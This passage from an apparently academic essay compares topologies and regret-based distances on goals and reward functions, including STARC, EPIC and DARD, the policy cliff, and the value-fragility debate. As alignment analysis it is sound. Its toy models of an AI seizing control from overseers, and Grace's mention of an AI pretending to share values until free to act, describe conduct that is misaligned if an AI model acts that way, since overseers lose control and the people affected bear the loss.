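On the space of functions whose values converge to a limit as n grows, only the uniform topology satisfies the same three conditions. This space is separable under the uniform distance, because the functions that take rational values and are constant from some outcome onward are dense in it. It is also complete, and Pettis's theorem rules out every other topology much as before. Raising one nearly best value slightly leaves the limit unchanged, so the clear-winner argument still works, and most functions in this space have a best outcome. On the space of all real functions, only the pointwise topology satisfies the conditions, and most functions have no best outcome.

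## Measuring the distance between goals by regret

Someone concerned with risk might count two goals as close if an agent that acts on one does nearly as well as possible by the other. Unlike separability or continuous addition, this criterion depends on what agents would do with their goals.

Suppose an agent with goal v chooses between two lotteries, p and q. Let u(p) be the expected utility of p under a goal u. If the agent takes q, then v(q) ≥ v(p), and its choice loses u(p) − u(q) in expected utility under u. The *worst-case regret* R(u, v) is the supremum of this loss over all pairs of lotteries with v(q) ≥ v(p).

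The definition compares lotteries in pairs, so it still works when v has no best outcome, and it also covers choices from restricted menus. If we counted only the choice from the full menu, the regret between two goals with the same unique best outcome would be zero however much they disagreed about everything else, even though their disagreement would matter once that outcome became unavailable.

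### Why worst-case regret gives the uniform topology

Suppose u and v differ by at most e at every outcome. An expected utility is an average of utilities, so u(p) and v(p) differ by at most e for every lottery p. If the agent takes q over p, then

u(p) − u(q) ≤ (v(p) + e) − (v(q) − e) ≤ 2e.

Choosing by v therefore never loses more than 2e, as measured by u. The factor of 2 is necessary. If u gives two outcomes 0.51 and 0.49 while v gives both 0.50, then e is 0.01, and an agent with goal v may choose the worse outcome and lose 0.02.

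For a converse, we have to fix the scale of the goals. Dividing every value of u by 100 changes no choice, so the regret is zero, but an outcome worth 1 is now worth 0.01. We therefore rescale each goal so that its values have infimum 0 and supremum 1. This is possible for every goal except complete indifference, which we discuss in the next section.

If R(u, v) ≤ d for two rescaled goals u and v, then they differ by at most 2d at every outcome. We first assume that v has a best outcome b, with v(b) = 1, and a worst outcome w, with v(w) = 0.

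1. An agent with goal v would take b over any other outcome, so no outcome beats b by more than d under u. The supremum of u is 1, so u(b) ≥ 1 − d. In the same way, u(w) ≤ d.
2. Take any outcome n and let t = v(n). Let L be the lottery that gives b with probability t and w otherwise. Since v(L) = t, the agent is indifferent between n and L and could take either. Hence u(n) and u(L) differ by at most d.
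3. The value u(L) = t·u(b) + (1 − t)·u(w) lies between t − td and t + (1 − t)d, so it differs from t by at most d.
4. Combining the last two steps, u(n) differs from v(n) by at most 2d.

If v has no best or worst outcome, we can use outcomes with values close to 1 and 0 instead. The same steps give the bound with an error that vanishes as those values approach 1 and 0.

For rescaled goals, worst-case regret is therefore between half and twice the uniform distance, so it induces the uniform topology. In this topology, most rescaled goals have a best outcome. The earlier proof still works with a small change. To keep the range from 0 to 1, we raise one nearly best value to 1 and cap all the others slightly below 1.

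The two inequalities also imply that the regret of acting on u, measured by v, is at most four times the regret of acting on v, measured by u.

Pointwise closeness does not limit regret. Let u give 1 to outcome 1,000,001 and 0 to every other outcome, and let v do the same with outcome 1,000,002. These goals agree on the first million outcomes, and with weights 2⁻ⁿ the distance between them is less than 2 to the power −1,000,000. But an agent with goal v would choose outcome 1,000,002 over outcome 1,000,001, and its regret measured by u would be 1, the largest possible. The same example works with any number in place of a million, so agreement on finitely many outcomes cannot guarantee low regret.

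### Agents with limited reach

That example assumes that the agent can bring about outcome 1,000,001 for certain. Suppose instead that it can obtain each outcome n with probability at most a(n), and that these caps have a finite sum. (The sum must be at least 1, or no lottery would respect the caps.) If the agent takes q over p, and both lotteries respect the caps, then

u(p) − u(q) ≤ Σ (p(n) − q(n))(u(n) − v(n)) ≤ Σ a(n)|u(n) − v(n)|.

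The first step holds because v(p) − v(q) is zero or negative, so subtracting it cannot lower the left side. The second step holds because p(n) and q(n) both lie between 0 and a(n).

The right side is a summed weighted distance, which gives the pointwise topology. For such an agent, pointwise closeness is enough to make regret small. If a(n) = 1/n², any two goals that agree on the first million outcomes have a regret of less than one millionth. The two goals in the last example have a regret of less than two trillionths.

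The relevant topology therefore depends on the agent's power. Suppose an agent can direct a fixed probability c to any lottery, while the remaining probability goes to the same default outcome whatever it chooses. It can still choose between any two lotteries, but each loss is multiplied by c. Its worst-case regret is c times R(u, v), which gives the uniform topology for every positive c, just as weights with a positive infimum do. But the size of c limits how much the agent's choices can lose. If c is one billionth, no choice can lose more than a billionth of the range of utilities.

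It is not enough for the caps to tend to zero. Let a(n) = 1/n, let u give 1 to the even outcomes after the millionth and 0 to the rest, and let v do the same with the odd ones. The caps on the odd outcomes between one million and eight million add up to more than 1, and so do the caps on the even ones. An agent with goal v can therefore put all its probability on odd outcomes that u values at 0, when it could have put it all on even outcomes that u values at 1. Its regret, measured by u, is 1. The speed at which the caps tend to zero matters because an agent can spread its probability over many remote outcomes at once. The speed at which the weights tended to zero didn't matter for the weighted distances discussed earlier, because those took only the largest weighted difference.

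For an agent with limited reach, a small weighted distance between two goals guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when the distance is not small. Suppose again that the caps are 1/n². Let u give 1 to outcome 2 and 0 to the rest, and let v give 0.1 to outcome 2, 1 to outcome 1,000,000 and 0 to the rest. The two goals differ by 0.9 at outcome 2. But the agent can hardly affect outcome 1,000,000, so under either goal it makes outcome 2 as likely as it can, with a regret of at most 10⁻¹¹.

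Caps with a finite sum also guarantee that an optimal lottery exists, even for a goal with no best outcome, if the agent can obtain every lottery that respects the caps. The optimal lottery gives outcomes above a threshold value their full caps, gives outcomes below it nothing, and divides the remaining probability among outcomes exactly at it. When there is no best outcome, the outcomes above a level near the supremum have a very small total cap, because the caps have a finite sum. The threshold is found by lowering that level until the total reaches 1. Any other lottery that respects the caps can only move probability to outcomes that are no better, so it cannot do better.

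For example, let u(n) = 1 − 1/n and let the caps be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The caps from outcome 2 onward add up to exactly 1, so the optimal lottery gives outcome 1 probability zero and every other outcome its full cap. Its expected utility is about 0.614. In Wyeth and Hutter's "Caution" example, which has the same payoffs, no policy is optimal because the agent can secure any payoff with certainty.

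This agent would still gain from more power. If the cap on outcome 3 doubled from 1/4 to 1/2, the agent could move a probability of 1/4 from outcome 2 to outcome 3 and gain about 0.04. An agent with a unique best outcome also gains from a higher cap on that outcome, until it can obtain the outcome with certainty. So when an agent's reach is limited, whether its goal has a best outcome is a poor guide to whether it wants more power.

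### STARC metrics

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to maximise a reward. Researchers who train systems this way need a measure of how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of such distances based on regret. It assumes finitely many states and actions. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

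The straight-line (L2) distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they would make an agent behave. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it a long way but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 or by −0.001 gives two reward functions that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes such irrelevant differences before it measures distance:

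1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all the reward functions that differ from it only by two harmless changes. One change, *potential shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from one term for the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. The other change redistributes an action's reward among the states it might lead to without changing the expected reward.
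2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm, to remove differences of scale.
3. *Measure.* Take the distance between the two results, again by some norm.

Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) is one way to canonicalise. It takes any fixed policy and replaces the reward for an action with the expected gain from taking that action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start.

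Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 3 and 1. If the fixed policy picks each action half the time, VAL subtracts the average reward of 2 and leaves 1 and −1. Normalising by the L2 norm gives about 0.71 and −0.71. Rewards of 10 and 4 become 3 and −3, and then 0.71 and −0.71 again, so their STARC distance from the first pair is 0. Rewards of 1 and 3 become −0.71 and 0.71, at a distance of 2, the maximum. The plain L2 distance reverses this order, putting the equivalent rewards of 10 and 4 about 7.6 from the first pair and the opposite rewards of 1 and 3 only about 2.8 from it.

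Skalse and colleagues measure the regret of switching from policy π₁ to policy π₂ as J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where the second reward function ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. They compare this regret with the *range* of J₁, the difference between its highest and lowest values over all policies. A distance d between reward functions is *sound* if, for some constant U, every such switch has regret of at most U·d times the range. It is *complete* if, for some positive constant L, every pair of reward functions has such a switch with regret of at least L·d times the range. A small distance is sufficient for low regret if d is sound, and necessary if d is complete.

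"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that it is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It also proves that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Let r be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. If d₁ and d₂ are sound and complete, then r ≤ U₁d₁ and r ≥ L₂d₂, so d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the bound in the other direction. (Reward functions that value all policies equally need separate treatment.) Distances that agree up to constant factors have the same open sets, so in a finite environment this standard of regret determines the topology.

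### Why finiteness matters for STARC

The constants U and L can depend on the environment. Suppose there is one state and a million actions, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. A second reward function is the same except that action A drops from 1 to 0 and action B rises from 0 to 1. VAL subtracts the average of 1/2 from every reward, which leaves a vector of length 500 for each function. The difference between the two vectors has length √2, so the L2 distance after normalising is about 0.003. But an agent with the second reward function could switch from always taking A to always taking B, which raises its reward under the second function and loses the full range of reward under the first. U must therefore be more than 350.

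With n actions, the constant U must be at least √(n/8), so no single value works for every n. If we instead normalise and measure by the largest entry, the distance between these two reward functions is 2 for every n. Both versions are STARC metrics, and they induce the same topology for any fixed number of actions, but the factor between them grows without limit as n increases. With infinitely many outcomes, "STARC distance" would no longer determine a single topology, and we would again have to choose a norm.

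Skalse and colleagues leave extending their theorems to continuous environments for future work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies STARC to learning from behaviour and also assumes finitely many states and actions.

The distance can still be estimated by sampling in continuous environments. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves to a target. Their estimates put five hand-made reward functions in the expected order of distance from the true reward function. The nearest was a version of the true function changed only by potential shaping, and the furthest was the negative of the true function. But the estimate for the shaped version was about 0.90, although its real distance is 0, probably because the estimate sums absolute values, so all the sampling noise adds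 to it.

### How STARC compares with EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, also remove potential shaping and differences of scale. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be independent of how the environment responds to actions. It adjusts each reward function using average rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then measures how strongly the two adjusted functions correlate. Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD to take the environment's transitions into account.

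EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but Skalse and colleagues object that the bound is relative to the size of the reward function rather than the range of values policies can achieve. A reward function might give 1,000 for transitions that never happen, while the best and worst policies differ in value by only 1. A loss of 1 is then tiny compared with the size of the reward function, even though it is the most the agent could lose.

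EPIC can also give a positive distance to two reward functions that always rank policies the same way. For example, suppose only one action in one state brings any reward, and it may lead to either of two states. One reward function gives 1 for the first state and 0.5 for the second, and the other gives 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Whatever the probabilities of the two states, both functions rank policies by how often they take the action, with early uses counting for more.

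DARD has a similar defect. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good. In this environment, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance.

To test how well these distances track regret in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured regret only for optimal policies, whereas the theorems cover every switch between policies. The table shows the results when each method uses the L2 norm throughout.

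| Distance | Uses the environment's transitions | Proven relation to regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Upper bound, relative to the size of the reward function | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | None | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | Yes | Upper and lower bounds, relative to the range of policy values | 0.856 |

The choice of norm also affected the results. The correlation for VAL rose to 0.873 when the sum of absolute values replaced the L2 norm. The correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation method fell to 0.052 when the researchers combined the method with two versions of the largest-entry norm. All norms give the same topology in these finite environments, so a correct topology does not guarantee a useful measurement.

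Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation STARC requires. Comparing reward functions directly is meant to avoid training a policy for each one, but VAL requires estimating each state's value under a fixed policy, which can take about as much computation. They propose another distance, SRRD, for cases where the data cover few of the conceivable transitions, because the averages in EPIC and DARD can then depend on rewards that nobody has observed. On a 10-by-10 grid, for instance, there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

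### Continuous values and discontinuous choices

Two goals can be very close yet lead an agent to act completely differently. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy changes when the reward function changes slightly. The value of acting optimally, however, changes smoothly. If no reward changes by more than d, this value changes by at most d/(1 − γ), the same bound as for the value of a fixed sequence of states.

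The optimal action itself can jump, because when two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward function can make either of them the only best action. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule can then switch abruptly from one to the other. Randomising evenly among the tied actions does not prevent the jump. With m tied actions, a tiny change can raise the probability of one of them from 1/m to 1, which moves at least half of the total probability. If the best action is unique for a reward function and for all those near it, the optimal policy does change continuously.

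Xu argues that such ties are common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound argument and a fabricated one with the same answer receive the same reward, and a slight imperfection in the reward can determine which one the model produces. Developers can also use the jumps deliberately, by adding a small bonus or penalty that tips the model towards the behaviour they want.

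A large change in behaviour can involve only a small regret, because an agent near a tie loses little by its own standard whichever option it takes. Suppose an AI can either defer to the people who oversee it or seize control from them. Its goal u assigns 0.801 to deferring and 0.800 to seizing control, so it defers. Let v be the same goal, except that it assigns 0.002 more to seizing control, for a value of 0.802. With goal v the AI seizes control, which loses only 0.001 as measured by u.

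As in the earlier shutdown example, neither preference is generic, because each persists under small enough changes to the goal. Exact ties are negligible, but goals near a tie can still be likely, depending on how training produces goals.

Xu proves that *entropy regularisation*, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices partly random, makes the policy change continuously again. Suppose the AI in the example maximises expected utility plus 0.01 times the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness. It then seizes control with probability 0.475 under the first goal and 0.525 under the second. This removes the jump, but the AI seizes control about half the time under either goal.

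### Which goals have to be close

The loss to people depends on their goal. Let h represent what people want, with a value of 0.9 for the AI deferring and 0 for it seizing control. When the AI's goal changes from u to v, people lose 0.9. The loss is this large because u and v are both far from h, each differing from it by at least 0.8 in the value assigned to seizing control.

If the AI's goal is within e of the human goal h at every outcome, then by the first inequality people lose at most 2e from any choice the AI makes. In the example, the AI defers whenever its goal differs from h by less than 0.45 at both outcomes. An AI whose goal is very close to h can still switch abruptly between two options, but only where people would be nearly indifferent between them.

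Knowing that two AI goals are close is useful only if we also know how far one of them is from the human goal. If an AI goal u is within 0.01 of the human goal h, and another AI goal v is within 0.002 of u, then v is within 0.012 of h, and people lose at most 0.024 if an AI acts on v. A developer who shows only that a new model's goal is almost the same as the last model's has not shown that either is safe.

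### Whether small differences in values are catastrophic

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI with almost the right values would still produce a future with almost no value. In the well-known essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that if an AI's designers got everything else right but left out one thing that humans value, the future could turn out dull and pointless. In one of his examples, an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever.

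Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that this makes small differences catastrophic. Removing a component of value is a large change, and Grace argues that smaller errors are the relevant kind for systems trained on a lot of data. For example, a face drawn without a nose does not look like a typical face, but systems that learn from photographs seldom leave out the nose.

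A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between pleasant experiences, x, and variety, y, and that people value the result at xy. The best division is half and half, which gives a value of 0.25. An AI that maximises x alone puts everything into pleasant experiences, and the value to people is 0. An AI with slightly wrong weights, which maximises x to the power 1.1 times y to the power 0.9, chooses x = 0.55 and y = 0.45. The value is then 0.2475, a loss of 1%. With exponents of 1 on x and 0.01 on y, the loss is about 96%.

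The inequality between regret and uniform distance supports Grace in one respect. If an AI's goal is within 0.01 of the human goal at every outcome, its choices lose at most 2% of the full range of human utility. Yudkowsky's example of a goal without boredom does not contradict this, because that goal is not uniformly close to the human one. It might assign a utility of nearly 1 to the endlessly repeated experience, while ours assigns nearly 0.

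But a goal whose formula looks almost right can still be far from the human goal in the uniform distance. Suppose people care whether some great good ever arrives but not when, so that arrival in any year is worth 1 and no arrival is worth 0. An AI values arrival in year n at 0.999ⁿ. Its annual discount factor is wrong by only 0.001, but it values arrival in year 10,000 at less than 0.0001. It would give up certain arrival in that year for a one in 10,000 chance of arrival now. By the human goal, that trade loses 0.9999 in expectation. Any discount factor below 1, however close to 1, produces losses this large when the arrival is late enough. Grace allows for such cases in a footnote, noting that the tolerable error could be zero in some dimensions.

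The dispute therefore depends partly on which kind of closeness training provides. A test on a finite set of examples can show at most that a learned goal approximately agrees with the intended one on those examples, which is pointwise closeness. As Skalse and colleagues point out, optimising a learned reward function shifts the distribution of situations, so accuracy on the test data may not carry over to the new distribution. Grace's comparison with faces concerns typical outputs of a system that imitates its data. An agent that searches for the outcome with the highest learned value is more likely to find errors in the learned goal.

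Suppose a learned goal is within 0.01 of the human goal on all but one of a million outcomes, but values the remaining outcome at 1 when people value it at 0. The learned goal will almost certainly be accurate to within 0.01 on an outcome drawn at random. But an agent that can choose any outcome may pick the bad one and lose everything. If the agent can't give any outcome a probability above 0.001, its choices lose at most 0.021, with up to 0.02 from the small errors and 0.001 from the large one.

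Grace mentions that an AI's values might differ greatly from human values because training data are finite, or because training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share the intended values until it is free to act. Grace expects the first problem to shrink with more data. Skalse and Abate's results suggest another source of error that more data would not remove. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone wants from what they do, using a model of how people's choices relate to their preferences. Even with perfect data on behaviour, a very mild mistake in that model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function, as measured by STARC distance. This result covers only one way of learning values, and other methods may be less sensitive.

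Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a correct model of behaviour can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, if someone always takes tea over coffee, tea might be worth 0.51 to them and coffee 0.50, or tea might be worth 1 and coffee 0. An AI that has to decide how much risk to take to get them tea needs to know which.

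Grace also argues that human values form a region rather than a point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, its control of the future would be no worse in expectation, for any given person, than control by other humans. Grace concedes that this could still be a huge loss compared with a future shaped by one's own values. The regret between two people's goals also depends on what an agent acting on them could do, since two people who agree about every choice either is likely to face may disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy.

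## Goals that differ as functions but agree as preferences

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes none of an agent's choices between lotteries. If v = au + b with a > 0, every lottery p has expected utility v(p) = a·u(p) + b, so v ranks lotteries as u does. Two such functions are *equivalent under positive affine change*. Conversely, if two non-constant bounded functions rank all lotteries alike, choosing by one never causes regret as measured by the other, so by the previous section's bound their rescaled versions are equal at every outcome.

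A space of utility functions therefore contains many functions for each preference. If a goal is just what an agent prefers, equivalent functions should arguably count as one goal. The several ways to merge them differ most in how they treat *complete indifference*, the preference of an agent that does not care which outcome occurs.

### The quotient topology

The *quotient topology* is the standard topology on a space formed by merging points. In this topology, a set of preferences is open if the utility functions that represent its members form an open set.

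In this topology, the only neighbourhood of complete indifference is the whole space. To prove this for bounded functions with the uniform distance, take any open set of preferences that contains complete indifference. The functions representing its members form an open set containing the zero function, so for some r > 0 they include every function whose values all lie within r of zero. Dividing any bounded function u by a large enough positive number brings its values within this range. If u has values between −50 and 50 and r is 0.01, dividing by 10,000 is enough. The scaled function represents the same preference as u, so the open set contains that preference too.

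In this topology, every neighbourhood of complete indifference contains every preference, but every other preference has a neighbourhood that excludes complete indifference. No distance function can define a topology with this asymmetry, because the distance between two preferences is the same in both directions.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) uses a topology of this kind to study how a society should combine its members' preferences. Brandl represents every preference except complete indifference by a utility function with infimum 0 and supremum 1, and defines the distance between two preferences as the largest difference in expected utility between their functions. Brandl then adds complete indifference as a point whose only neighbourhood is the whole space.

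Merging equivalent functions does not settle whether most goals have a best outcome. Let E be a nowhere dense set of functions that contains every function equivalent to one of its members. The corresponding set of preferences is then nowhere dense in the quotient:

1. Take any non-empty open set W of preferences. The functions that represent its members form an open set, which contains a non-empty open set V with no members in E.
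2. Add to V every function equivalent to one of its members. The result is a union of stretched and shifted copies of V, so it is open, and it still has no members in E.
3. The preferences these functions represent form a non-empty open subset of W that contains no preference from E.

In the uniform topology on bounded functions, the functions with no best outcome form such a set E, so most preferences in the quotient have a best outcome. In the pointwise topology on all real functions, the functions for which a given outcome n is best also form such a set, because every neighbourhood leaves the value of some other outcome unrestricted, and that value can exceed the value of n. Since there are countably many outcomes, most preferences in this quotient have no best outcome. The reversal therefore does not come from counting equivalent functions separately.

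### When only the ranking of outcomes counts

We can treat more utility functions as the same goal if we ignore attitudes to risk. Suppose one function gives three outcomes the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0, 0.25 and 1. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but only an agent with the first function prefers the middle outcome to a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst.

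Economists often check whether a model's results change continuously with an agent's utility function, and then draw conclusions about small changes in preferences. Schenone (2025), in *Final Topology for Preference Spaces*, looks for the topology on preferences that justifies this step for every model. This topology is the quotient of the pointwise topology on utility functions that treats all functions that rank the outcomes alike as one point.

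A basic open set in this topology fixes the strict ranking of finitely many pairs of outcomes. For example, one such set contains every preference that ranks outcomes 2 and 3 above outcome 1, regardless of how it ranks 2 against 3. Complete indifference has no strict rankings, so its only neighbourhood is again the whole space.

Even when complete indifference is allowed, the preferences that rank outcome 1 above outcome 2 form an open set, because the inequality u(1) > u(2) survives small changes to u. A 2021 draft of Schenone's article therefore went too far in concluding that the topology is trivial in this case, meaning that only the empty set and the whole space are open. The published proofs give the description above instead.

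Some oddities remain even when complete indifference is excluded. For k ≥ 2, the functions (0, 1/k, 1) on three outcomes all represent the same strict preference, but as k grows they converge to (0, 0, 1), which ties the first two outcomes. A sequence that repeats this strict preference forever therefore converges both to it and to the preference with the tie. This cannot happen in a *Hausdorff* space, where any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. Schenone proves that a space containing all the strict preferences is Hausdorff only if it contains no preference with a tie. But no continuous path in the space of strict preferences joins two different preferences, because some pair of outcomes would have to tie before swapping places.

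Excluding ties makes little difference to claims about most goals. With numbered outcomes, preferences with ties form a meager set in Schenone's topology, and most preferences have no best outcome whether or not we exclude those with ties.

### Closed convergence and the compact-open topology

Economists usually give preferences one topology and utility functions another. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) uses the standard topology for each to study when data on an agent's choices reveal its utility function.

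For preferences they use *closed convergence*, which treats a preference as the set of pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. A sequence of preferences converges to a limit if two conditions hold:

- Every pair in the limit is approached by pairs from the successive preferences.
- Every pair that infinitely many of the preferences come arbitrarily close to is in the limit.

Roughly, two preferences are close if they lead to similar choices between similar options.

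Utility functions can be given the *compact-open topology*, in which functions converge if they converge uniformly on every compact set of outcomes. If an outcome is an amount of some resource, each basic neighbourhood restricts a function's values only over a bounded range of amounts, so two agents can count as close even if they disagree completely about amounts above a million. If the outcomes are discrete, every compact set is finite and the topology is that of pointwise convergence.

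When outcomes are numbered, having no ties is generic among utility functions under the pointwise topology but not among preferences under closed convergence. Under closed convergence, two preferences are close if they rank some finite list of outcomes the same way, with the same ties. The preferences that tie outcomes 1 and 2 therefore form an open set. Having no best outcome is generic under both topologies, because an outcome outside any finite list can be better than everything on it.

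When agents rank lotteries over finitely many outcomes, complete indifference is also an isolated point in the topology of closed convergence. Every other preference can be represented by a utility function with lowest value 0 and highest value 1. Any sequence of these functions has a subsequence that converges to a function with the same lowest and highest values. The corresponding preferences converge to the preference that this limit represents, which is not complete indifference. So no sequence of other preferences converges to complete indifference, whereas in the quotient topology every sequence does.

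Back (1986), in *Concepts of similarity for utility functions*, connects the two standard topologies, using a version of the compact-open topology that applies even when agents have different sets of options. Caterino and Ceppitelli (2015), in *Jointly continuous utility functions on submetrizable kω-spaces*, state the theorem precisely. For many spaces of options, including ordinary finite-dimensional ones, we can choose a utility function for each preference so that close preferences are represented by close functions. If the preferences are *locally non-satiated*, close chosen functions also represent close preferences.

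A preference is locally non-satiated if every outcome has a better one arbitrarily near it. This excludes complete indifference, but it also excludes every preference with a best outcome. Economists assume local non-satiation for convenience, but assuming it here would settle in advance whether goals have a best outcome. It also cannot hold for numbered outcomes, because they have no other outcomes arbitrarily near them.

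### Rescaling before measuring distance

Choosing one utility function to represent each preference does not always keep that function away from indifference. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which the preference never changes and every utility function has length 1, but the functions converge to a constant, which represents indifference. With two outcomes, for instance, the values 0.712 and 0.702 have length about 1 and favour the first outcome. We can shrink the gap between them while keeping the length at 1, so that both values approach 0.707.

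This rescaling fails because most of the length comes from a constant that affects no choice. Chambers and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the worst prize the value 0 and the best prize the value 1. They then prove that, for a broad class of preferences over uncertain amounts of money, convergence of preferences implies convergence of these utility functions. This requires knowing which prizes are best and worst, which is reasonable for money because people prefer more of it, but in general the best and worst outcomes differ from goal to goal.

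We could instead require each goal to have infimum 0 and supremum 1, as in the previous section. Among goals with values between 0 and 1, this condition is generic in the pointwise topology, because the values of a generic goal are dense in that range. In the uniform topology, the goals that meet the condition are nowhere dense, since shrinking the values slightly towards 1/2 breaks it and sufficiently small further changes cannot restore it. Even goals that meet the condition can converge pointwise to indifference. For example, the goals that give 1 to outcome n and 0 to the rest converge to the zero goal as n grows.

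### A reversal with finitely many states

With finitely many states, the choice of norm doesn't affect which properties are generic, but rescaling still can. A reward function is *indifferent* if it gives every policy the same value. If some reward function gives two policies different values, the indifferent ones form a linear subspace of lower dimension than the whole space, so they are nowhere dense in the usual topology.

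Under the STARC metrics of the previous section, which compare reward functions after removing harmless differences and rescaling, the indifferent functions are no longer negligible. Removing harmless differences turns every indifferent function into zero. Rescaling then divides every other function by its norm, which gives it norm 1, but Skalse and colleagues leave the zero function as it is because its norm is 0. If the same norm also measures distance, every indifferent function is at distance exactly 1 from every function that isn't indifferent. The ball of radius 1/2 around an indifferent function therefore contains only indifferent functions, so they form an open set.

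This set is not meager. Indifferent functions are all at distance 0 from one another, so the closure of any non-empty set of them contains the whole set. Since the whole set is open, no non-empty set of indifferent functions is nowhere dense. A countable union of nowhere dense sets therefore contains no indifferent functions.

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Each reward function is a point in a plane, and the indifferent ones lie on the diagonal. A STARC metric reduces the plane to three isolated points, one for functions that favour the first action, one for those that favour the second and one for indifference. The rewards (0.501, 0.499) are about 0.0014 from (0.5, 0.5) in the plane, but the STARC distance between them is 1. The STARC distance from (0.501, 0.499) to (1,000, 0) is zero. Having a single best action is generic in the plane but not under the STARC metric, because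 the indifferent functions form an open set in which no function has a single best action.

The rule for zero reflects a requirement on any sound distance, which must keep indifferent reward functions at least a fixed distance from all others. Suppose R₂ is indifferent and R₁ is not. Because R₂ ranks all policies equally, an agent with R₂ may switch from the best policy under R₁ to the worst, losing the full range of values under R₁. Soundness limits this loss to U·d times the range, so the distance d must be at least 1/U.

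### Which goal measures the regret

The argument for isolating indifference relies on distance being symmetric, but regret need not be. For example, the space might contain the bounded utility functions with infimum 0 and supremum 1, plus complete indifference. An indifferent agent's regret can be 1, the maximum, when measured by any other goal, but any other agent's regret is 0 when measured by complete indifference, which assigns every outcome the same utility.

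There are three natural ways to turn these regrets into a topology. They treat complete indifference differently, but each gives the uniform topology on all other goals.

| Goals v count as close to u when | Neighbourhoods of complete indifference | Status of complete indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on v causes little regret measured by u | Only the whole space | Nowhere dense |
| Acting on u causes little regret measured by v | Include one that contains nothing else | Generic |
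| Both regrets are small | Include one that contains nothing else | Neither meager nor generic |

The first row is the quotient topology again. In the second, the set containing only complete indifference is open. The loss under complete indifference is always zero, so it belongs to every neighbourhood of every other goal, and the set is also dense. Every property of complete indifference is therefore generic, including having a best outcome and having ties.

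Excluding complete indifference removes this disagreement but leaves open how to treat nearly indifferent goals. Suppose one goal assigns 0.500 to deferring to human overseers and 0.501 to seizing control, and another reverses these values. The two utility functions are very close, but rescaling puts them as far apart as possible because agents with these goals always choose differently. The rescaling convention is therefore as much a part of the topology as the weights on outcomes.

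The right convention depends on how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate prove that the difference in value between two policies equals the difference after STARC's rescaling, multiplied by the size that the rescaling removed. That size doesn't affect the choices of an agent that always picks the best option, but it does affect those of an agent that also receives a bonus for randomness, as in the earlier example with a weight of 0.01. With values of 0.500 for deferring and 0.501 for seizing control, that agent seizes control only slightly more than half the time. With values of 0 and 1, which express the same preference, it does so almost every time, so the two functions should not count as the same goal for this agent.

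## Whether there is a right topology

Physicists comparing spacetimes and game theorists comparing beliefs have also had to choose between topologies that lead to different conclusions. In relativity, one well-developed position is that no topology suits every inquiry, so the choice should depend on the question. In game theory, an influential approach derives the topology from how people would behave. Both positions can also be applied to goals.

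### Stable properties of spacetime

General relativity describes a universe by a *metric*, a field that determines lengths, durations and the paths light can take. Because nobody can measure a metric exactly, Hawking (1971) argued in *Stable and Generic Properties in General Relativity* that a property of a metric is physically significant only if it is *stable* in some appropriate topology, meaning that every sufficiently close metric also has the property.

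Hawking describes several topologies. In the *compact-open topology*, two metrics are close if they nearly agree on some bounded region, however much they differ outside it. In the *open topology*, they must nearly agree everywhere, and the allowed difference can shrink towards zero arbitrarily fast far away.

The choice of topology affects claims about time travel. A *closed timelike curve* is a path on which a traveller who never outruns light arrives back in their own past. A spacetime metric is *stably causal* if small changes to it, even made everywhere at once, do not create such a curve. Under the compact-open topology, no metric would be stably causal, because every neighbourhood leaves the metric unrestricted outside a bounded region, and a closed timelike curve can be put there. The proof that most goals have no best outcome in the pointwise topology uses the same freedom, since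 each neighbourhood restricts utilities for only a finite list of outcomes and a better outcome can be put outside that list.

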